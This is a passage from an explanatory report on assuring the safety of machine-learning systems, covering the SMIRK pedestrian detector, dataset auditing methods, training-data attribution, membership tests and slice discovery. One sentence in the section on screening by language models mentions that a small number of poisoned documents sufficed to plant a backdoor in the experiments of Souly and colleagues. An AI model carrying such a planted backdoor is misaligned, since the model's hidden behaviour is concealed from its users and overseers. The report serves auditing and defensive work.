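In the fourth stage, model learning, developers train candidate models, choose one using the internal tests, and record their decisions throughout. In the fifth, verification, people independent of the developers test the chosen model against every safety requirement. In the sixth, deployment, the model is connected to the rest of the system and they are tested together.

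SMIRK's developers generated their images in a simulator, using eight human figures. Three appeared in the development data, two in the internal test data and three, including a child and a construction worker, in the verification data. Engineers from another company led the verification. But all the images came from the same simulator, and every figure followed the same set of routes, so the verification data tested the network on new figures more than on new conditions.

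### What SMIRK's tests found

The network draws a box around each pedestrian it detects. To score it, the testers compared this box with the correct one:

IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area they cover

A detection counted as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) was at least 0.5. Any other box counted as a false positive, even if it contained part of a real person for whom the car should brake. Counting such boxes as false positives overstates the risk of ghost braking.

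The network also gives each box a confidence score. The developers set the cut-off at 0.448, which gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% per image on their validation data. On the internal test data, the rate within 80 metres was 0.42%. A second defence, an anomaly detector, compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction is poor, the image probably differs from the training data, and SMIRK doesn't brake.

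These are the results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

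The anomaly detector brought the false-positive rate below the limit, but it also rejected many real pedestrians. The number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres rose about 18-fold, from 165 to 2,972.

The paper concludes that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row shows that the complete system failed one of them as originally written. That requirement allows repeated misses in 1% of sequences, whereas the test report uses a limit of 3%.

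The averages also hid a weakness at the edge of the picture. On the internal test data, the network found 99.9% of pedestrians overall but only 78% of those at the edge. Such images made up 0.6% of the data but accounted for 169 of the 191 misses. A person at the edge may be about to step in front of the car, so an auditor would want a separate limit for this group.

### The evidence in the safety case

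A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones that evidence can support. In AMLAS, the main claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in its intended environment. The smaller claims are that these requirements are the right ones, that the data are good enough, that the model passes its tests, and that it still works inside the complete system.

SMIRK's developers supported these claims with 34 documents and other items, including records of formal reviews, checks of the data, and test results. To test the whole system, they listed 2,430 combinations of conditions involving pedestrians and chose 25 that together included every possible pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car. These tests could still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

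AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that the engineers have already identified the system's hazards correctly. A hazard they overlooked could make the car dangerous even if every claim in the component's safety case is true.

### The hospital comparison

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI and applied it to a model that predicts sepsis in premature babies at a Dutch hospital. They analysed data collection, model development and clinical use separately. For data collection, they listed five hazards: the dataset might break privacy rules, be unbalanced, contain wrong labels, be too small, or include features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. They count these limitations as hazards because they treat data collection as a system of its own, with the dataset as its output.

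The last of the five has no counterpart in the pedestrian detector. A baby's records depend partly on what the doctors suspected, as with the antibiotics in Epic's sepsis model, whereas a pedestrian is in the road whether or not anyone has noticed. The carmaker can fill a gap in its night scenes by recording more at night, but more records from the same hospital would contain the same clue. The team therefore has to remove the features that reflect the doctors' suspicions or use only information from before the doctors became suspicious.

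The hospital analysis also covers people whom a dataset check would miss. The model's alarms are only feedback if doctors are free to disregard them, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on them, the model effectively controls the doctors and a false alarm is more dangerous. However, the analysis sets no limit on how small or unbalanced a dataset can be. Rismani and colleagues' guideline leaves detailed safety requirements to a later step, while SMIRK's requirements had numbers that testers could check.

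### What the standards leave open

Two ISO documents guide this work for road vehicles. One of them, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. Under this standard, developers look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gaps in a dataset matter because they may cause these weaknesses.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. An analysis of malfunctions assigned the feature no special safety requirements because the driver remains responsible. An analysis under ISO 21448 still found a hazard, since the car could wrongly classify a road as suitable and encourage the driver to let go. The researchers traced the hazard to a possible flaw in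 what the perception model had learned.

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 guidance on AI, addresses data more directly by recommending a safety analysis of a dataset's requirements, design and implementation. It also distinguishes verification, which checks that the dataset meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it suits its intended use. Abbaspour and colleagues' *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* includes a sample requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated would fail verification. A set of 10,000 annotated images all taken at noon would pass verification but fail validation for a car that drives at night.

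Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), engineers working on BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, make a more basic criticism in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They say that ISO 21448 calls for translating an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes that someone has already done this. SMIRK illustrates the gap, because its developers took the 93% target from an example in AMLAS. They checked in simulation that it worked for SMIRK, but in their stated reasons they don't derive it from an acceptable accident rate.

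Werling and colleagues propose estimating how often each component fails and calculating the risk for the vehicle from that. In their example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the limited data, the estimated miss rates are *p₁* = 1/1002, *p₂* = 2/1002 and *p₃* = 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss:

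p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

That is about 11 failures in a million encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If something like heavy spray blinded two of them in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times higher than calculated. A test of 1,000 encounters would have a 90% chance of including no such case. Werling and colleagues therefore also analyse how the sensors' failures depend on each other.

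### Hazards that nobody lists

A common objection to these methods is that experts can list only the hazards they can imagine. Guide words help by prompting a team to consider possibilities it might have skipped, but someone still has to think of night scenes before asking whether they are missing. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result. They suggest that several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists.

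Comparing reviewers' lists can also help estimate how many problems everyone missed. SMIRK's developers used this method, called capture-recapture, when reviewing their documents. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, so if the two worked independently, the second probably found about half of all the problems, which would make 30 in total. Together they found 25, leaving about five. But if some problems are hard for everyone to notice, the reviewers' findings aren't independent and the estimate is too low. Automated searches for dangerous scenarios can help by finding combinations that no expert suggested. SMIRK's developers tested a fixed set of scenarios and left such searches for later work.

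Another objection is that nobody can write complete requirements for an open environment such as a public road. Hawkins and colleagues accept that writing them is very hard, because people's intentions for a system are much richer than any list of requirements. The National Academies point out that even a system used only as intended will meet new kinds of objects and vehicles, and that training examples can never specify the right response to every input.

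Developers can restrict where a system operates, as SMIRK's developers did by excluding night driving. The car then has to detect when it is outside those limits, and the component that does this may also rely on machine learning and make mistakes. Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar inputs, but a network tends to learn only the features it needs for its training task, so it may fail to detect a new object that differs in some other way. SMIRK's anomaly detector rejected all the cubes and pyramids in the verification data, which are easy to tell from people, but it also rejected thousands of images of pedestrians. It was so unreliable at close range that the developers turned it off for objects within 10 metres.

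The National Academies also call for continuous improvement, in which developers collect data on each new kind of object and retrain the system. This makes later encounters safer, but it can't protect the first person to encounter the system in a situation its developers didn't foresee.

### General-purpose models

These methods are harder to apply to a model with no single intended use. AMLAS mainly covers models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, and its test of relevance requires the developer to know where the model will operate. A chatbot or image generator may have millions of users with different aims.

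Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on text-to-image platforms, after eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people who develop or use such models. "Use of the platform" was too vague to analyse, so they narrowed it to making and publishing a video storyboard. This let them identify who controlled a hazard such as spreading false or harmful content. The user chooses the prompt and decides whether to publish the result, while the developers set the safety filter's threshold. As with SMIRK's cut-off, a strict filter blocks harmless images and a loose one lets harmful images through.

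Some of the causes Rismani and colleagues found were organisational. The people who trained a model often had no contact with those who had collected its data, and a safety analyst might not have time to review a dataset before launch. The researchers also added a cause that ordinary STPA doesn't usually consider: retraining or new uses can change what a model does faster than its safeguards change. An analysis done before release therefore needs to be updated afterwards. They think their method could also help with AI agents by showing where people lack control over them, but none of their three cases involved an agent.

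## How is a dataset inspected for flaws?

A dataset audit checks the data against written requirements, such as the AMLAS criteria of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. An auditor normally counts what the data covers, checks the labels, and then searches for duplicates and material that shouldn't be there. If a trained model exists, the auditor can also trace its behaviour back to the examples that caused it.

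### Coverage

For driving datasets, Abbaspour and colleagues list country, weather, lighting and type of road among the conditions that developers specify. Counting the images for each condition is easy, but a detector may handle night and rain separately and still fail on a rainy night. Auditors therefore also count combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the coverage of combinations of *t* conditions as

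coverage = combinations that appear in the data / combinations that could occur

Suppose each of 100,000 images has tags for ten conditions, and each condition has four possible values:

| Conditions combined | Possible combinations | Average images per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 720 | 6,250 |
| 3 | 7,680 | 1,563 |
| 5 | 258,048 | 98 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 |

The averages overstate coverage because some conditions are much rarer than others. If 10% of the images show night, 2% show snow and 1% show someone pushing a bicycle, and these are independent, only about two of the 100,000 images show all three. Because a single image is enough to count a combination as covered, it is better to set a minimum number. *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (2018) describes how to search for combinations that fall below such a minimum. It also notes that many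 combinations are of no interest, and excluding them shortens the list of data to collect.

An auditor with records from the system's real use can also calculate the share of combinations seen in use that are missing from the training data. If drivers encountered 700 pairs of conditions and the training set lacks 70 of them, the share is 10%.

The counts are exact, but they depend on the tags. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) points out that someone must first divide continuous quantities into a few ranges. If "night" begins at sunset, pictures taken at dusk count as night and can hide a total lack of pictures taken in the dark. A condition that nobody tagged won't appear in the count. A test set chosen for good coverage also contains far more rare cases than real use does, so its average error doesn't estimate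 the error rate in use.

### Agreement between annotators

The usual first check on labels is to have several people label the same examples. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. If two annotators each mark 5% of images as containing a pedestrian, completely at random, they will still agree on 90.5% of images. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

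If the annotators agree on 95% of images, κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47, which is much less impressive than 95%.

A high kappa shows that annotators are consistent, but they may all be wrong in the same way, like the assessors who marked down women in the hiring example. They can also influence each other through the labelling software. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) collected at least 11 opinions on each object in four well-known image collections. On some collections, annotators who saw a suggested label chose it more often than annotators who saw none.

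Measuring agreement also doesn't detect objects that nobody labelled. Penquitt and colleagues found that missing objects were the most common error in all four datasets, while wrong classes were rare. In KITTI, a driving dataset, the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects. Many of these were tiny or in areas KITTI's creators had deliberately left out. The number of missing objects that were clear and at least 40 pixels high was equal to 2.4% of the original number of labels.

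### Confident learning

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so auditors often use a model to pick out suspicious ones. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, and train a model on all but one part at a time. Each example then gets predictions from a model that hasn't trained on it.
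2. For each class, average the probability that the model gives to that class over all the examples with that label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and pick the most probable. If it differs from the label, flag the example.
4. Count the flags for each pair of classes, and scale the counts up to estimate how many labels are wrong.

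Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. The model gives a picture labelled "fox" a probability of 0.10 for fox and 0.85 for dog. Only dog reaches its threshold, so the method flags the label. Separate thresholds help because a model may be overconfident about dogs in general, which raises the dog threshold. For the last step, suppose 1,000 pictures are labelled "fox", and 600 of them reach a threshold, 540 for fox and 60 for dog. Since 60 is 10% of 600, the method estimates that 10% of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

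*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) reports the best-known use of the method, a search of ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. Five paid workers checked each flagged example, and it counted as an error if fewer than three accepted the original label. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flags. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with rates ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% in QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. For ImageNet the figure was 5.8%, or 2,916 images.

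Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models unchanged. But on the mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a new label, the order almost reversed. NASNet fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models had learned to reproduce the annotators' systematic mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if these mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

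Part of this reversal may come from the use of a ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels. The set consists of images for which that network's prediction differed from the original label, and a closely related network's predictions would tend to differ too. The models are also old. Even so, in a dataset with many wrong labels, the model with the best score may not be the best model.

### How many errors the method misses

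Researchers first tested confident learning by changing labels at random and seeing whether it found the changes. It did well, but real errors are harder to find.

| Data | Flags that were right | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with 20% of labels changed | 67–70% | 86–88% |
| ImageNet, checked by experts | 41% | about 24% |
| RVL-CDIP test pages, checked in full | 40–57% | 11–23% |

The ImageNet row comes from a follow-up in which experts also checked 1,000 images that the method had not flagged. They found problems with 16% of these labels, usually because the image showed two labelled things. The method had flagged only 11% of ImageNet, so most of the errors were in the unflagged images, and the true error rate was closer to 20% than 6%.

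RVL-CDIP allows the most thorough comparison, because people eventually checked all of it. It has 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letters and invoices. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven students inspect every page over about two years, and a project leader reviewed all their doubtful cases. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. The students' agreement, measured on 1,500 pages, had a kappa of 0.74, so the review isn't perfect either.

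On the test pages, Larson and Leach counted 11.8% of labels as wrong or doubtful, but confident learning estimated only 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. The most accurate of the 11 models found the fewest errors. This happened because the mistakes followed a pattern. Of the wrongly labelled "letters" that had a correct category, 84% were memos, and a model trained on thousands of such pages learns to classify those memos as letters too, with high confidence. Confident learning works best on errors that look random, but a hazard is more likely to come from consistent errors.

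*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that, of the labels the method flagged as wrong, 92% to 97% were wrong in several noisy versions of CIFAR-10, but only 46% to 80% were wrong in collections of food photographs.

An auditor should use a random sample to estimate the error rate, and confident learning to decide where to look for errors to fix. Before the full review, a sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages gave an estimated error rate of 9.8%, less than one percentage point below the eventual figure for those pages. When the researchers used confident learning to rank the test pages by how likely their labels were to be wrong, 35% to 40% of the top 4,719 had wrong labels, about three times the share in a random selection.

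### Duplicates

Copies of test records in the training data inflate scores, and at web scale nobody can compare every document with every other. A common shortcut for text is MinHash. It breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and reduces these to, say, 100 numbers, in such a way that the chance of two documents sharing any given number equals the proportion of word runs they have in common. The software puts the numbers into 20 groups of five and compares two documents in detail only if at least one whole group matches. If *s* is the proportion in common, the chance of this is

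1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

The search has a 99.96% chance of finding two documents that share 80% of their word runs, an 80% chance if they share 60%, and a 19% chance if they share 40%. It is therefore very reliable for near-copies but poor for loose rewrites. The auditor can change how much overlap is needed for likely detection by adjusting the size and number of the groups.

A similar tool for images, perceptual hashing, gives nearly identical pictures nearly identical codes. It fails on scanned documents, because two scans of one page can differ in noise and angle, and two copies of one form differ in what people wrote on them. Larson and Leach instead used a neural network to find the ten training pages most like each test page, then compared the visual details and text of each pair. They concluded that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

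They checked this method against 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand. Every pair it reported was a real match, but it missed about one match in six. The true miss rate may be higher, because all the pairs had already passed the first stage, so the check couldn't count matches lost there.

Whether two purchase orders on the same form are "duplicates" depends on the task. Larson and Leach count them as duplicates because the task is to recognise the type of document, which the form reveals. If the task were to read the prices, they would be legitimate separate examples.

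They also looked for shortcuts by training a model on one suspicious feature alone. Lawyers had stamped a code on most of the pages, and a classifier given only these codes identified the document type 69% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Among the handwritten pages in their sample, 99.9% of the codes began with a 5.

Some of these flaws raise scores and others lower them. After the researchers fixed the labels, duplicates and codes together, the retrained models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher, apparently because the wrong labels had lowered scores more than the other flaws had raised them.

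### Unwanted content

Large collections also contain material that nobody should distribute. Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers, in a dataset that researchers had used since 2015.

The most serious known flaw was found in LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images on the web that a German nonprofit published in 2022. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse material. Thiel used the dataset's own safety scores to narrow the search, then had specialist services compare the images with codes of known abuse images, so that the researchers did not have to view them. This and further searches for similar images identified 3,226 suspected entries,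 and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000.

LAION withdrew the dataset. In August 2024 it released a new version without 2,236 links that it had matched to lists from child-protection organisations. This didn't change the models that developers had already trained on the original.

The suspected entries made up about one in 1.8 million, so an auditor who inspected a million entries at random would probably have found one or none. The search worked because it looked for something specific. But it was bound to miss some cases, since many links were dead and codes computed from known images can't identify new ones.

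### Screening by language models

When developers have no list of known examples of the content they are looking for, they increasingly ask a language model to judge each document, or train a small classifier on such judgments. Shanghai AI Lab's *Safactory* (2025) describes several ready-made pipelines that clean, deduplicate and score data automatically. It warns that these pipelines fix their rules and thresholds in advance, so they can miss problems when the purpose of the data changes.

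Even small error rates can matter a great deal when a large dataset is screened. A screen might catch 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. In a collection of 10 million documents, 10,000 of them harmful, it would catch 9,000 harmful documents, miss 1,000 and wrongly flag 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of its flags would be right. Deleting everything it flags might be acceptable, but the 1,000 missed documents are four times the number that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their experiments.

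How accurately models find flaws depends on the task. In the MMLU study, flagging questions where every model disagreed with the answer key produced no confirmed false alarms but missed most of the known errors. In the audit of a medical test, a second review upheld most of Claude Opus 5.5's flags. Both cases involved short questions with definite answers, and checking those is easier than judging whether a web page is harmful. Screening documents one at a time will also miss harmful traits that no single example shows.

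A screen's false alarms can fall mostly on one group of people. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that the word list used to filter C4, a large collection of web text, had removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6% of those in White American English. An auditor should therefore also sample the documents a screen has removed and count them by group, as for coverage.

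### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Suppose a model has already given a dangerous answer. The direct way to find out whether a particular example caused it is to retrain the model without that example, but nobody can do this for millions of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If *n* is the number of training examples, removing example *z* should change the loss on a test case by about

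(1/n) × g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how the loss on one example changes as each model parameter changes. *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained model, which affects how far the parameters would move if one example were removed from the training data.

The simplest "model" is an average. Take 100 numbers that average 50, one of which is 150. The same method estimates that removing the 150 would lower the average by 100/100 = 1. The true figure is 1.01. The estimate is close because the loss is a simple curve with one lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly.

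Researchers validate an attribution method by training many models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the method correctly predicted which subsets would raise or lower the loss on a test case. They need several runs per subset because the random seed also affects a model's answers. In 2020 Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones.

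The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. For a model with 8 billion parameters, *H* would have 64 billion billion entries, so large-scale methods approximate it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2024) searched 160 billion tokens of training text for the passages responsible for the factual answers of a model that size. Their influence method was worse than an ordinary keyword search at finding passages that stated the fact, but better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer when they trained it on those passages again. An auditor who wants to repair the model needs the second kind of passage, which may not mention the fact.

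In 2025 Ilyas and Engstrom introduced a more exact attribution method, MAGIC, which very closely predicted the results of retraining for small networks and fine-tuned language models. But it has to work back through the entire training run for each answer the auditor wants to explain, which is impractical for the largest models. That year the National Academies also described such methods, which it called "data debuggers", as useful but labour-intensive. At present, attribution is better for finding examples that may have caused an answer than for proving which one did.

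### Was this document in the training data?

Many developers don't disclose their training data. A membership test tries to determine from the model whether a given document was in that data. A hospital might use one to check whether somebody trained a model on its records, and an evaluator might use one to look for contamination. These tests rely on a model usually giving each successive word a higher probability in text it was trained on than in other text.

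But a document can be unsurprising for other reasons, such as being full of clichés. The auditor therefore needs a comparison set of similar documents that were definitely not in the training data. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, split each document into passages, score them, and combine the scores so that a few very familiar passages can stand out. They then calculate

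p = (1 + comparison documents that score at least as high) / (1 + all comparison documents)

With 99 comparison documents, a paper that outscores them all gets p = 0.01. If the paper was not in the training data and is otherwise like the comparison documents, the chance of a p-value that low is 1%.

The similarity condition is essential. Suppose the suspect articles date from 2020 and the comparison articles were published after the model's release. The newer articles mention people and events absent from the model's training data, so they will be more surprising to the model even if it never trained on the older ones. In one study, Niu and colleagues compare books published by 2021 with books from 2023, so the results may partly reflect the books' age. In another, on medical questions and answers, they deliberately filled the comparison set with long answers. When few of the tested records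 had been in training, the share of false accusations rose above the 10% limit that the method was supposed to guarantee.

Even with a good comparison set, the test finds only some of the documents it should. The table shows how many it found at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Documents | How the model used them | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6% |
| Synthetic web text | Fine-tuning, ten passes | 15.2% |
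| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning, two passes | 53.5% |

If only 10 of 1,000 papers had been in the training data, the test would correctly flag one or two and wrongly flag about ten. The test is much more reliable for whole collections. When half of the papers in a collection had been in the training data, comparing the scores of 30 papers with those of the comparison set revealed a difference about 75% of the time, and comparing 100 papers did so every time. A publisher could therefore be fairly sure that a developer had used its journals without knowing which articles.

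### What different kinds of access allow

An auditor with the full dataset can run every check on it, including the search for duplicates. But tracing a model's behaviour to its training data also requires the trained model and usually details of how the developer trained it. The auditor should also ask for file names and other records, since in RVL-CDIP the file names alone predicted the type of document as accurately as the stamped codes did.

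An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how common a flaw is, but not to rule out a rare one. If 3,000 random examples contain no harmful material, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the dataset is harmful, which in LAION-5B would still allow nearly 6 million entries. Duplicates are even harder to find by sampling, because a 10% sample contains both members of only 1% of duplicate pairs. The developer might also choose the sample, in which case the auditor can't use it to estimate how common a flaw is.

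An auditor who has only the model can't measure coverage or label errors in the training data, and has to rely on membership tests and the model's behaviour. Even the membership tests of Niu and colleagues require the probability the model assigns to each word in a text the auditor supplies, and some documents already known to be in or out of the training data. For fine-tuning data, they also require the model as it was before fine-tuning. A chatbot that returns only replies provides none of these.

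## How is a trained model tested for hidden weaknesses?

Even a sound dataset can produce a faulty model, so auditors also test the trained model with inputs chosen to check whether it behaves as required.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. A stratified test divides the test set by some feature and compares the results, for example by measuring a skin-disease classifier's accuracy separately for each skin type. A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as X-rays from another hospital, photographs from an unfamiliar camera or records from a later year. A contrastive test changes one detail of an input and compares the outputs. For a model that rates how similar two sentences are, an auditor can calculate

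rating("a woman is walking", "a doctor is walking") − rating("a man is walking", "a doctor is walking")

If the model doesn't associate doctors with either sex, the difference should average about zero over many such sentences.

A stratified test works only if someone has recorded the feature. A shifted test usually produces an average, and a drop in that average doesn't show which patients are affected or why. A contrastive test can isolate the detail responsible, but only if the auditor thinks of that detail first. It doesn't need correct answers, only a rule for how the two outputs should compare.

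Auditors can also run these tests on several copies of a model, retrained with different random seeds, and check whether the copies differ more than sampling noise would explain. D'Amour and colleagues did this with ten copies of a skin-disease classifier. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did, but smaller groups give noisier results. The researchers therefore shuffled the skin-type labels among the images to see how much accuracy would vary in random groups of the same sizes. Of the four skin types they checked, only one, with 798 images, showed noticeably more variation than chance would suggest (p = 0.03).

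### Groups that nobody labelled

Medical labels are often coarse. "Lung cancer", for example, covers tumours that look different and need different treatment. A model may miss one kind with little effect on its average score. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

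Their most worrying case involved chest drains, tubes that a model can use as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs. One network had an overall AUC of 0.87, but using a radiologist's labels for drains, they found that it was 0.94 for patients with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whose doctors had already found the problem.

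Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such groups. In one, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test set accordingly. This showed that a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones. There were only 38 subtle fractures, so the lower figure reflects about four misses. The expert may also leave an important group off the list.

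Another way is to look through the model's mistakes for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest drains. This takes less labelling, but a rare pattern is easy to overlook.

Software can also cluster images that have similar features inside the model and compare the clusters' error rates. Among images of collapsed lungs, 17% of those in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The same method barely separated the known subgroups in a collection of bone and joint X-rays.

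### Slice discovery

Researchers call this automated search "slice discovery", where a slice is a group of examples that share some characteristic. One well-known method is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It first converts each image into a list of numbers using a network trained to match pictures with text, so that similar images get similar numbers. It then groups images that are alike in content, correct label and model prediction, and looks for words that describe each group.

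Eyuboglu and colleagues measured how often slice discovery works by setting up 1,235 cases in which they knew of a group that the model handled badly. The group was rare in training, had unusually many wrong labels, or lacked a misleading feature that the model relied on. Domino found 36% of these groups, while earlier methods found at most 23%. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no failing groups.

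*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method for models that first predict describable features of an image, such as "dark skin", and then use those features to choose an answer. The method groups mistakes into slices that involve similar errors about these features. It did better than Domino in tests on four image collections with known failing groups. On average, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching slice belonged to the known group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. But someone has to label the features, and in these tests the labels included the ones that defined the failing groups. The method may do much worse when nobody has thought of the relevant feature.

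Searching a network's internal features can also miss hidden weaknesses. Training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation (*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, 2026), so the features may contain little trace of a difference in how a scanner produced the image, even if that difference causes errors.

On real medical images, slice discovery can reveal larger gaps in accuracy than grouping patients by their recorded details. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of Domino to chest X-rays and skin lesions. On the X-rays, it consistently found groups with less than 60% accuracy, although most groups were around 90%. Dividing patients by sex, age and other recorded details revealed no group with accuracy that low.

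The model correctly classified only 5% of one group of skin lesions. The group contained 721 harmless and 17 malignant lesions, so the model must have classified nearly all the harmless ones as malignant. The grouping method could itself explain this result, because the software forms groups partly by the model's predictions. When cancer is rare, most lesions that a model flags as malignant are false alarms, so a group made up mostly of flagged lesions will have low accuracy even if they have nothing else in common.

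A person also has to work out what the images in a group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images and asked them to describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then tested the detector on new images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than usual for that object. Descriptions based on Domino's groups were correct 73% of the time, compared with 49% for another slice-discovery method and 35% for randomly chosen mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

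Students' descriptions were no more reliable for groups that looked consistent. When at least 15 of a group's 20 images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups the software had found. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the software looks for errors. For example, it may pick out the few snowy photographs that the detector got wrong, which makes snow look like a problem even though the detector handles most snowy scenes well. An auditor should therefore check each suspected weakness on fresh examples before collecting new data to fix it.

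### Behavioural tests for language software

Slice discovery needs a large set of existing examples. Auditors can also write their own. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), researchers adapted an idea from ordinary software testing into a method called CheckList. The auditor draws up a grid with a row for each ability the task requires, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three types of test, shown here with results for Google's commercial tool for judging whether a text is positive or negative:

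| Type of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple cases with known answers | "The food is not poor" should not count as negative | 54.2% |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't matter | Replacing one place name in a tweet with another | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive | 34.6% |

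The tool dates from 2019, so these rates don't describe current products. They also measure failures on constructed examples, and the failure rate on customers' texts may differ greatly.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether the method helps people find bugs. They gave 18 people with experience in language software two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Six others received the list of abilities and averaged 5.5. The remaining six received both the list and a tool for generating sentences from templates, and they averaged 6.2, so most of the improvement came from the short list. The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but someone who hadn't written any of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

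The method also helped a Microsoft team whose product had already been through many rounds of testing and customer complaints. In a session of about five hours, the team ran roughly 20 new tests and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

Researchers don't always check whether a testing method helps improve models. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 papers that proposed ways to test neural networks. Every paper inadequately handled at least three of ten common pitfalls. None measured whether its test inputs could help a model do better on data from a different distribution.

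### How many clean trials are enough?

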